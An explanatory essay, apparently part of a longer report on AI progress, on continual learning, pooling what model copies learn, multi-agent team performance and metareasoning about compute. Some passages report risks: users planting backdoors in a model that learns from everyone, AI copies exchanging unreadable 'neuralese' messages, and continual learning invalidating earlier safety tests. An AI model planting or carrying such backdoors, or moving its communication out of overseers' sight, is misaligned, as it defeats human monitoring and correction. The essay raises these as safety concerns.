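Test-time training changes the weights for a single task and then discards the changes. If a puzzle comes with three worked examples, a program might rotate and reflect them to make more, fine-tune the model on the enlarged set, and then ask it to solve the puzzle. Forgetting hardly matters because the changes are temporary, but the model also keeps nothing it learned.

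Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) used puzzles of this kind in *Self-Adapting Language Models* to test SEAL, the method in which a model writes its own training material or update instructions. A model with about a billion weights chose how to transform the examples and how long to train on them. It solved none of the eight test puzzles from context alone. Its choices led to the right answer in 20% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 72.5% afterwards. A setup designed by people solved all eight, but Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that such a setup could solve.

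They also tested whether SEAL could store facts. A model with 7 billion weights read a passage, wrote out some of its implications, trained on them, and then answered questions without seeing the passage. The results show how much the form of the training material matters:

| Training material | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
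| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage itself had almost no effect. After reinforcement learning, the model produced slightly better material than GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

SEAL takes a lot of computation because it scores each candidate piece of training material by fine-tuning and testing a whole model, which took 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five candidates for each passage, required 500 such trials, or four to six hours if a single machine ran them in turn. Each passage also came with questions and correct answers, which are rarely available in ordinary work. As the model learned passages one after another, it still forgot earlier ones, and its scores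 on them gradually fell.

In *Nested Learning*, Google researchers Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce forgetting by changing the model's design. In an ordinary Transformer, the record of the context changes with every token, while the weights never change after training. The researchers added groups of weights that update at speeds in between. The fast groups adapt to recent text but soon lose it. The slow groups keep older knowledge for longer and can restore some of what the fast groups lose.

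In one test, a model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text in its context, and translate both into English. An ordinary model did far worse this way than when it learned each language separately. A version with three extra levels of memory almost matched the scores the ordinary model got when it learned the languages separately. Behrouz and colleagues also trained a new design, Hope, from scratch. With 1.3 billion weights, it averaged 58.0% on a set of language and reasoning tests, compared with 53.4% for a Transformer. The Transformer was better at recalling details from short texts.

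These are good results for small models, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion weights, according to the Transformer article, nearly 800 times as many as Hope had. Behrouz and colleagues say forgetting is not solved in general, since a network with limited capacity has to lose some information to make room for more. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said the method was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less".

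### How far the problem has been solved

Staff at the large laboratories have been more optimistic. Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might not be as difficult as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning "out in the wild", according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*.

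By late 2026, no large laboratory had publicly shown a widely used model that keeps updating its weights as it works. In August, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still treated this ability, known as continual learning, as a future development. A month later, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra was asked what technical obstacle could keep superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036. He named a failure to solve continual learning as one possibility, but thought it unlikely.

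Work published in 2026 has solved smaller parts of the problem. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) stores an agent's past attempts and keeps retraining the model on them while the agent works. On one adversarial task, this caused less forgetting than in-context learning and helped more with later scenarios. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) starts by extracting reusable lessons from sessions that developers would otherwise throw away. Researchers are still working out how to measure progress. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an agent moves to a new assignment only after it passes the current level, and it can reuse what it learned along the way.

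Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind his algorithm. Results on language models don't yet support a claim that strong.

A company can get part of the benefit more crudely by collecting records of its model's work, training on them and releasing a new version. A reader of Patel's 2025 essay who had helped write the AI 2027 scenario expected continual learning to arrive this way, with extra fine-tuning every week and eventually every day.

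### The argument for pooling

Patel expects dramatic effects mainly because AIs, unlike people, could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies". One model would in effect learn every job in the economy. A thousand copies each working a 40-hour week would together gain about twenty years of work experience every week. Patel thinks such a model might become superintelligent quite quickly, even if nobody improved the algorithms further.

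The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar point earlier. He listed replication, cultural learning and recursive improvement as features that contribute little to AI progress now but will contribute more once AI reaches human level. Replication means a developer can copy a trained system cheaply, and cultural learning means AIs can learn from one another. Ngo thinks advantages in data, compute and algorithms probably matter more, but he focused on the other three because people had discussed them less.

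Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, attributes the advantage of copies to bandwidth. A sentence carries roughly a hundred bits of information, while copies of a model can exchange a number for every weight. With a trillion weights and 16 bits for each, one update contains 16 trillion bits, about the same as 160 billion sentences.

Most of those bits are redundant, however, because a program calculates the update from the old weights and the record of the job. Another copy with the same weights could calculate the same update from that record. A record of 100,000 tokens fits into about 200 kilobytes, a ten-millionth of the size of the update. Sending the update instead of the record saves the other copies some computation but gives them no more information about the job. Hinton's comparison does explain why AIs could share experience much better than people can. People can't give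 a colleague a complete record of a working day, and a colleague who had one would still need a day to go through it.

Low bandwidth may even have helped people. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that because people can communicate so little, they had to develop abstractions that put a lot of meaning into a few words. AIs that can exchange everything may have less need for such abstractions.

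### Ways to combine what copies learn

The simplest way for copies to pool what they learn is to share a store of notes. In *Learning on the Job*, Mistral Large did best with a store built by a different model, Anthropic's Sonnet. Its success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, and the share of tasks it solved in all four attempts rose from 3.1% to 9.3%. So notes can pass between models with entirely different weights. People can also read the notes and delete the wrong ones. But each copy has to find and reread the notes whenever it needs them.

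Copies could also train on one another's outputs. SEAL's results with GPT-4.1 show that one model can learn facts well from another's explanations, at least for a single passage. Learning skills from records is harder. Genewein and colleagues note that a learner watching someone else's decisions can miss causes it needs to know about. Suppose one copy restarts a server because someone phones to say it has crashed, and the record omits the call. Another copy trained on that record might learn to restart servers that are working.

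Merging the weights directly is quick, but it can fail even when every copy has learned its own job perfectly. For example, two copies of the tiny model could each start with both weights at 0, and then one could train on job A and the other on job B.

| Model | Weights | Answer to job A (should be 2) | Answer to job B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on A | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Copy trained on B | 3 and 0 | 3 | 3 |
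| Average of the two copies | 2 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Sum of their changes | 4 and 1 | 5 | 4 |
| One model trained on both jobs | 3 and −1 | 2 | 3 |

Neither way of merging gets either job right, because both jobs use the first weight. If each job had used only its own weight, adding the changes would have preserved both skills. Real jobs share many abilities, such as language and planning, and those shared abilities are also why experience in one job would be useful in another.

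Combining gradients avoids this problem. The copies keep identical weights, each one calculates the gradient for its own job, and a program averages the gradients before every step. In the example, repeated steps lead to 3 and −1. Large training runs already do this across thousands of chips. Communication can be slow, because sending 16 trillion bits takes almost half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, but links inside a data centre are much faster. Training on a token also takes about three times as much computation as reading it, so a company that trained once on everything its model processed would use roughly three times as much computation for learning as for the work.

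If a thousand copies combine their gradients, they amount to one model training on a thousand jobs at once. This deals with interference between those jobs, but the model can still forget how to do jobs that no copy is currently doing.

The last option is for copies to pass their internal states directly. As a model reads, it turns each token into long lists of numbers that it uses to predict what comes next. One copy could send these lists to another, which would then not have to read the same text. A list of 10,000 numbers at 16 bits each has about 10,000 times as many bits as a token from a vocabulary of 100,000. But only a model with the same or very similar weights can use the lists, so copies that had learned different things might misread one another. What a copy receives also lasts only as long as its context, unless training stores it in the weights. In a comment on Patel's 2025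 essay, Greenblatt says that better continual learning may well come from building on in-context learning, perhaps with messages in this form, which researchers call neuralese and people can't read. He warns that this would greatly increase the risk of misaligned AI.

Copies also run more efficiently when they share one set of weights, because a chip can load the weights once and use them for many requests at the same time. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 pieces of text at once, and a single user with private weights might need over 100 times as much computation for the same work. A thousand copies with different weights would lose most of this efficiency unless their differences fitted into small LoRA adapters. Patel accepts that merging the copies back into one model may be harder than updating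 a single user's weights, but he expects researchers to solve this too.

### Mistakes that copies share

Averaging helps most when copies make different mistakes, because the errors partly cancel. Copies that started from the same weights will tend to have the same blind spots. Suppose n copies each make an estimate, with errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of c. Averaging them is then only as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

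n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

A thousand copies with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 5 independent copies, and adding another thousand barely changes that. Working in different jobs could make the copies more varied, and Patel expects AI minds to become more diverse when they learn from different experience. But merging them into a single model each week would remove much of that variety.

Pooling can also spread one copy's error to the others. If a copy wrongly concludes that a shortcut is safe and writes this in the shared notes, the others may start using the shortcut. Their records then look like a thousand separate confirmations that it is safe. Patel also warns that users could plant backdoors, which are hidden triggers for harmful behaviour, in a model that learns from everyone. Engineers can delete a false note, but if an error is stored in the model's weights, they can't easily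 tell which of a trillion weights to correct.

A company would therefore have to test each merged model before using it widely. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that if a model keeps learning after release, its earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. Testing adds to the generation time even if the copies learn quickly.

### Does experience at work speed up AI research?

A thousand copies won't learn a thousand times as much as one, because many of their experiences will be alike. Another essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggests the benefit might follow a power law in the number of copies. If the remaining error fell as the number of copies to the power −0.1, a thousand copies would have half the error of one, and halving it again would take a million copies. A reader replied that some jobs would keep offering new lessons to far more copies. In AI research, he expected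 even the billionth copy to see important things that all the others had missed.

Greenblatt doubts that learning on the job would lead to superintelligence quickly if each lesson takes a lot of computation. He points out that an AI that learned as efficiently as a person, in both data and computation, would become vastly superhuman almost at once with existing chips. He estimates that a training run of 10^27 operations would give such an AI more than 3,000 human lifetimes of learning. So if AIs match people's data efficiency without such a jump, they must be using more computation than people do to learn from each experience. He expects AI to automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people do.

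Learning from ordinary work also seems unlikely to improve AI research much. A model that has learned the bookkeeping habits of a million companies would be extremely valuable, and its owner could spend the revenue on more chips. But knowing how those companies file their invoices wouldn't help it design an optimizer. Some general skills would probably carry over, such as noticing early that a plan is failing. In the feedback model, this looks more like a one-time gain in the quality of AI researchers than a change in r.

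Patel describes a different loop, in which the best model attracts the most users, learns the most from them and moves further ahead. That could make one company dominant, but it would accelerate AI progress as a whole only if the extra experience kept making the model better at finding the next improvement.

Pooling experience of AI research would help more directly. If a hundred research agents were each about to try the same bad idea, a record of the first failure would save 99 experiments. This could help a lot when compute for experiments is the bottleneck, although the shared record can't grow faster than experiments finish.

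A more basic disagreement is whether AI needs wide experience before a takeoff. Some people argue that getting good at solving problems takes long exposure to real ones, which come up only so fast. On that view, AI would have to learn by doing jobs across the economy, and progress would be slower and easier to see coming. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AIs could first do research inside a data centre until they found a learning method that needs no more data than a person does. They could then gather the data for other jobs in a few months.

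If Forethought is right about the order of events, pooled learning would spread the results of a takeoff to the rest of the economy after the acceleration had begun. Forethought's argument depends on AI researchers finding that learning method with little outside experience. Coding and mathematics are the easiest subjects to practise inside a data centre, because a program can check the answers. Judging which research ideas are worth a large training run is much harder to practise there, and pooled experience from real research projects could help most with that judgement.

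## How much can many AIs achieve together that one cannot?

A company can put many copies of a model to work on the same job. The group might finish sooner, cost less or produce a better result than a single agent would, but it won't always do all three. For example, a group that works ten times as fast as one agent may cost twenty times as much.

### Four ways to organise a group

In the simplest design, several agents attempt the same problem independently. If each has a one in ten chance of solving it, ten agents have a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 have a 90% chance. This is useful if a program can recognise a correct answer, as a proof checker can. Otherwise the agents can vote, which works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

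In the lead-agent design, one agent divides up the work and helpers do it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of researching a company merger. An agent working alone searched the news, then the company's filings, but covered too little of the topic. A lead agent splits the question into parts that don't depend on one another. One helper researches news and regulation, another the official filings, and a third the merger's effect on operations. Each helper starts with its own instructions and an almost empty context, and all three search at the same time. The lead agent compares their summaries and then writes the answer. If the news and the filings give different prices, it can first send a helper to find out why.

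Splitting the work also saves memory. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* points out that an agent doing five separate subtasks in a row still holds the text of the first four in memory when it starts the fifth. But the lead agent sees only summaries, so if a helper leaves out an important detail, no other agent will know about it.

Agents can also work as peers, discussing each other's answers or posting on a shared forum. If each agent sends one message to every other agent, a group of N agents must read N(N − 1) messages, according to *s³* (2026), a project that trains models to work in groups. That is 12 messages for four agents, 240 for sixteen and 9,900 for a hundred.

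The last design is a market. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for the right to take the next step. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and whoever completes the task collects the reward. Suppose a planner bids 2, then a calculator bids 5, a checker bids 8, and success pays 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 5, the calculator pays 5 and receives 8, and the checker pays 8 and receives 10, so all three profit. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 8. An agent therefore earns money by leaving the task in a state that another agent will pay to take over. Bankrupt agents drop out, and the system makes modified copies of rich ones.

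### The speed limit on parallel work

Some steps have to wait for others. If a fraction p of a job can be split evenly among n agents, the group finishes the job faster than one agent by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

When 90% of a job can be split among agents, 100 agents can do it about nine times faster than one, and no number of agents can do it more than ten times faster.

| Share of the job that can be split | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit |
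|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Real groups do worse than this, because they spend time communicating and the parts of a task rarely take equally long. *SquidAgent* (2026), a method for deciding when to split work, starts from the fact that a parallel stage takes as long as its slowest worker. If nine parts take ten minutes each and the tenth takes an hour, ten agents need an hour to do the work, while one agent would need two and a half hours.

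The extra speed usually requires more total computation. Ord's essay *Swarm scaling*, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 475* (2026), finds that a group of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four processed half as many tokens as the single agent, so in theory the group could finish in half the time. More generally, using ten times as many agents achieved as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, so n agents do the work of roughly n^0.5 to n^0.7 agents. At that rate, a hundred agents do the work of 10 to 25, and a thousand do the work of about 30 to 125.

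A physics project found a similar trade-off. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) compares groups of 5, 18 and 48 agents with pairs of agents working separately. The groups of 48 used 936 to 979 million tokens, while each pair used 70 to 143 million. After the same number of tokens, the groups of 18 and 48 had made less progress than the pairs, but they reached better final results and took less time. In software development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight.

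### Do groups get better results?

In 2025 Anthropic built a research system with a lead agent and several helpers. According to Epoch AI, it did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's own test. But it used about 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from coordination and how much from extra computation.

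Kim and colleagues separated the two by giving groups and single agents the same total budget. They ran 260 combinations of model, design and test, with groups of up to four agents. The group designs were a lead agent, peer discussion, a mixture of both, and independent agents whose answers a program simply joined together. The table compares the best and worst group designs with one agent.

| Test | One agent's success rate | Best group design | Worst group design |
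|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tests and designs, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. They did best on financial questions, which divide into separate parts. In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and placed the blocks. A group split the same task among three agents, but only the third did necessary work. The first researched the recipe, and the second checked an inventory that all of them could already see.

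Kim and colleagues also conclude that groups stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The office tasks don't fit that rule, and the full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results. The AI models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old. Comparing groups with single agents on equal budgets tests whether a group is a good use of a fixed amount of computation, but a laboratory in a hurry may be willing to pay for more.

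Groups seem to do better when a program can score every attempt. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights 12 long tasks, including speeding up code for chips and writing mathematics that a computer can check. They ran about 100 agents separately for up to 12 hours each, and also ran ten teams of ten whose members shared a forum. In both cases they kept only the best result. The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average.

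Larger teams did not keep improving. On four tasks, Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100, and the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%. On all four, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. The reason why small teams win is partly statistical:

expected best score = average score + spread × a factor that grows with the number of attempts

If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten attempts should beat the average by about 1.54 standard deviations, and the best of 100 by about 2.51. On a task about classifying points in a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. One team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from the variation in scores. This formula correctly predicted whether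 teams or single agents would do better on 9 of the 12 tasks.

Communication helped on this task. The best of ten separate agents scored 69.1 on average, ten points less than a team of ten that worked for the same time. Doubling a single agent's time from six hours to twelve raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, and two agents working together for six hours did better. Ord's exchange rate between agents and tokens therefore holds only until a single agent can't make good use of more tokens.

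Adding a manager to assign the work made these teams worse, although lead agents had done best on Kim and colleagues' financial questions. Perhaps a manager is more useful when the parts of a job are clear from the start. When nobody knows which approach will work, agents may do better if they each choose an approach and copy whatever succeeds.

The market design has promising but less consistent results. Qi and colleagues gave all their agents the same underlying model but different instructions, and limited what each one could do. On financial questions the market scored 60%, and a single agent with every tool scored 45%. In a chip-design task the market beat a single agent using the same model by about 9%. On mathematics problems it averaged 43.9%, which is worse than the single agent's 51.9%, although its best run scored 57.0%.

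### Large teams in software and mathematics

Some companies now use hundreds or thousands of agents at once. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 to solve a long-standing mathematical problem. Most of them may have pursued ideas that led nowhere, so the result doesn't show how many were needed. In early 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had many agents build a web browser together. Willison puts the number in the thousands, and Cursor says the browser fell far short of polished software.

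Cursor later told agents to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in another programming language from its 835-page manual. The agents had no internet access and couldn't see the original code or its tests, though the models had probably seen the public code in training. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes the design as a tree in which planner agents divide the project into smaller and smaller pieces and worker agents write the code.

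The first version of this system had severe coordination problems. In one run, agents saved 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times the pace of the improved version, but most of this work was wasted. Their changes conflicted more than 70,000 times, and 1,173 agents edited the same file. Planners that had no information about one another built three separate packages for the same database language.

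Cursor's engineers made planners settle design questions before handing out work, had a neutral agent resolve conflicts, and blocked changes to overgrown files until another agent had split them up. Conflicts fell below a thousand, with no change in the models or the time allowed. The new groups passed 73% to 85% of the tests within four hours, compared with 11% to 77% for the old ones, and the new groups all eventually passed every test. With one pairing of models, the finished program needed 9,908 lines of code instead of 64,305. Better coordination produced a large gain, although Cursor didn't formally compare the groups with a single agent.

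Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares how well a group of agents and separate agents find security flaws in 15 software projects. The group, 45 agents with a shared forum, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. The separate agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of its flaws were in code the separate agents had not been told to search. Within the sections the separate agents were assigned, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both would have found far more than the separate agents did alone.

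### Why AIs might coordinate better than people

Genewein and colleagues think a group of AIs could plausibly reach superintelligence together, just as a research institute can solve problems too broad for any one scientist. AIs would have several advantages over an institute's human staff.

Copying lets an AI workforce grow much faster than a human one. By one estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite, keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could increase its number of AI researchers 20-fold within hours by moving chips from other work. It could also copy an agent halfway through a project, along with everything in its context, whereas a human team has to explain the project to each newcomer.

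AIs communicate quickly, so an AI organisation might need far fewer layers of managers than a human one. Human organisations need those layers because nobody can listen to thousands of people, but the head of an AI organisation could in some sense talk to every worker. The amount it can read at once is still limited. If 1,000 agents each send a 1,000-token report, the lead agent has a million tokens to read, which fits into the largest context windows. With 10,000 agents it has ten million, so the reports have to be summarised first. Anthropic also notes that passing context to another agent takes about as much work as acting on it. People often hold long meetings because doing the work takes much longer than talking about it, which may not be true of AIs.

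Copies could also share a goal, which would avoid much of the rivalry and office politics in human organisations. But having the same weights doesn't guarantee cooperation. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players gain by cooperating but can be tempted to betray each other, the agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

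Newer models seem to coordinate better. When Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a game, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents produced many changes that were never merged into the shared program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mostly by not editing each other's files. Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes. All the games were bad, and naming one agent as chief executive made little difference. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected people to design organisations of agents much as they design companies, but now thinks AI can learn to organise work too.

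### Shared blind spots, hidden facts and slow reviews

Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. In Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a program the same name. When each agent in a group had to make its own impressive project, more than half chose one of two ideas, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems even though they could talk to each other. A thousand copies may therefore explore little more than a few would, for the same reason that averaging their judgements removes little error. Running different models together should help if they make different mistakes.

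Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts all four shared pointed to the wrong one, and the decisive facts were split between them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Human groups make the same mistake, because discussion tends to settle on what everyone already knows.

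In a 2025 study, Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways in which groups of agents fail. Kim and colleagues use three broader categories based on that work: poorly specified tasks, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking. Cursor's duplicate packages show how the first two can combine. Nobody had assigned the design decision to one planner, and the planners didn't tell each other what they were building.

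Kim and colleagues also estimate that errors multiply 17-fold among independent agents and about fourfold under a lead agent that checks their work. Those figures come from logs and measure the extra work that errors cause. The share of tasks that failed rose only 1.1 to 1.3 times, and how much errors multiplied didn't reliably predict results once other factors were included. The evidence that checking helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that working independently makes results 17 times worse.

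Checking the agents' work can become the slow step, though. Davenport argues that people can't keep track of more than about ten agents. If human review takes up a tenth of a project and can't be split, the project can go at most ten times faster, even if the agents do everything else instantly. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models teams of people who use AI. In its example, making each person's AI help ten times stronger cuts the shortest possible completion time only from 100 units to 55. Everyone produces more, so combining their work takes longer, and the ideal team shrinks from 100 people to 18.

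AI reviewers could remove much of this limit. Cursor used several kinds, including some that saw only the finished code and some that ran on different models. No single kind caught everything, but Cursor found review much cheaper than the work itself. Automatic checking works best in mathematics and in programming with good tests. Checking an idea for training a better AI often requires an experiment, and adding agents doesn't supply the chips to run it.

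### Are the gains reinvested?

AIs need to specialise to improve through cooperation, but today's groups often gain from working in parallel instead. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a group built from one model can ever benefit from the kind of diversity found among human specialists.

Cursor has come closer to real specialisation by using different models for different jobs. When GPT-5.5 did everything, its workers cost $9,373. When Opus 4.8 planned and the cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work, the workers cost $411 and the code was of similar quality. A company could spend the savings on more agents, but it can make this switch only once. Further savings would require an even cheaper worker model. Anthropic's security agents also specialised in particular kinds of flaw and built their own tools, which could make later searches cheaper if other agents reuse them.

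The market design comes closest to automatic reinvestment, because it lets successful agents produce modified copies. Over many tasks, this improves the mix of instructions in the group. But the underlying model and the method for modifying agents stay the same, so the process will probably run out of easy improvements.

### What this means for a takeoff

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam doubts that large groups will dramatically increase what AI can do. The experiments partly support him, since most of the gains are modest and teams of a hundred are already too large for some tasks. But a takeoff could still come from thousands of small teams working on different research questions, as long as the laboratory running them had enough good questions and enough chips to test the answers.

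Even so, faster research work shortens only part of the improvement loop. Suppose each new model takes three months, one for coding and analysis and two for training. If a hundred agents do the coding and analysis nine times as fast, the cycle still takes about 2.1 months, so models arrive only 1.4 times as often. To speed up progress much further, the agents would also have to shorten training or make each new model a much bigger improvement.

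Coordination could matter more through its effect on the exponent in Ord's figures. Estimates of r, the returns to software research, already include the loss from human researchers duplicating work and getting in each other's way. So r stays the same if AIs lose as much as people do, and falls in proportion to the exponent if they lose more. For example, if n human researchers have been worth n^0.7 but n AIs are worth only n^0.5, an r of 1.4 would fall to 1.0, where progress stops accelerating. Ord had hoped to find a lower exponent for AIs, but Clark reports that groups of agents behave much like human teams, which makes an intelligence explosion more likely than Ord had hoped.

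A method that made every group twice as productive, whatever its size, would give a one-time gain. A method that reduced the losses from adding more agents would help again each time the number of agents doubled. If it raised the exponent from 0.7 to 0.8, an r of 0.9 would rise to about 1.03, and a process that had been slowing would accelerate. Better sharing of hidden facts and fewer conflicts over shared code might reduce those losses, but Anthropic's tests of them didn't measure how much more research a larger group could do.

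## What does an AI gain by choosing what to think about, and for how long?

An AI can waste computation by checking an answer that is already right or running an experiment whose result won't change what it does. It can also stop thinking too soon. Better metareasoning, or control over its own thinking, would help it avoid both mistakes.

### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the standard theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and in a book from the same year. In this theory, a computation is worth doing if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the time and other resources it uses.

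Suppose an agent has to choose between two plans. Plan A will certainly earn 50. Plan B is equally likely to earn 0 or 80, so it earns 40 on average, and the agent should choose A. If a simulation first revealed B's true value, the agent would choose B half the time and earn 80, and otherwise choose A and earn 50. Its average would rise from 50 to 65, so the simulation is worth running if it costs less than 15. If B could earn only 0 or 45, the simulation would be worthless, because the agent would choose A either way.

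*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book, describes the ideal procedure. The agent keeps doing the available computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then acts.

Following this procedure exactly would defeat its purpose, because the value of a step depends on what the agent might find and what it would do next in each case. With ten possible computations at every point and two possible results for each, five steps can unfold in 3.2 million ways. Working through them could take much longer than solving the original problem, and deciding how many to consider would be another problem of the same kind.

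The simplest shortcut is to assume that the next step of thinking will be the last. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that whenever this shortcut recommends another step, the full calculation would too. But the shortcut often stops too early, because it can take several steps to change a decision. For example, an emergency manager might be deciding whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. If one simulation isn't enough to show that people can safely stay, the shortcut gives it no value, even though two or three together might settle the question.

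Hay and colleagues also prove a limit on how much thinking is worthwhile. On average, an agent following the best policy takes no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. In the example with two plans, perfect information is worth 15, so if each step cost 1, the agent should take at most 15 steps on average. It might take more in a particular case, because new evidence can cancel out old evidence. The agent is then back where it started, and another step is as worthwhile as the first.

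People seem to avoid these calculations by learning from experience when further thought is worthwhile. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, wrote a program that learns this in a similar way. It estimates the value of thinking further from two numbers that are fairly easy to calculate, the value of one more step and the value of perfect information, and learns by trial and error how much weight to give each. In one task, the program could pay for up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting one of two outcomes. Its results were at most 5.2% below the best possible, and about 20% better on average than those of the one-step shortcut.

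Callaway and colleagues illustrate the possible gain from choosing computations well with the 1997 chess match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by only 3.5 to 2.5. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about three, a ratio of nearly 70 million. That ratio greatly overstates the gain, because much of Kasparov's advantage came from decades of practice, which let him judge a position far better at a glance than Deep Blue could.

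### A worked example with ten problems

Suppose an AI has ten problems to solve. Five need 1 unit of thought each, four need 10 units each, and one can't be solved.

| Policy | Total cost | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Spend 10 units on every problem | 100 | 9 |
| Stop when a problem is solved, and give up after 10 units | 55 | 9 |
| Perfect allocation | 45 | 9 |
| Spend 4.5 units on every problem | 45 | 5 |

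Perfect allocation solves the same nine problems with 45 units instead of 100, a gain of about 2.2 times. Most of the reduction comes from the AI noticing when it has finished, which requires no foresight. This is easy if a program can check the answer, but much harder in open-ended research. The other 10 units of the reduction come from knowing in advance that one problem is hopeless.

Managing thinking also takes compute. If judging each problem's difficulty took 1 unit, perfect allocation would use 55 units in total, no better than stopping on time. At 5.5 units per problem, the whole gain would disappear.

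An AI can gain more from choosing how long to think when problems vary more in difficulty. If 99 problems need 1 unit each and the hundredth needs 100, giving every problem 100 units takes 10,000 units. Giving each problem only what it needs takes 199, about 50 times less.

### How models manage their effort

Long reasoning is expensive because a company pays for it every time someone uses the model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord says that longer reasoning can replace a tenfold increase in pretraining, but each use then costs about ten times as much. As an extreme example, he says a preview version of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve a task his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes.

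Developers can train a model to stop at a sensible point by penalising length. Suppose the model earns 1 point for a right answer and loses 0.01 for every thousand tokens. On an easy question, the chance of a right answer might rise from 90% after a thousand tokens to 92% after five thousand. The extra text adds 0.02 points on average but loses 0.04, so reinforcement learning favours the shorter answer. On a hard question, where the same extra text raises the chance from 20% to 60%, it favours the longer one. The model learns from many examples which kinds of question benefit from more thought, without calculating these values. But if the penalty is too large, it learns to give up on hard questions.

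Many models also have an adjustable effort level, which changes how much they reason before they answer. This leaves the decision to the user, who may not know how hard the question is.

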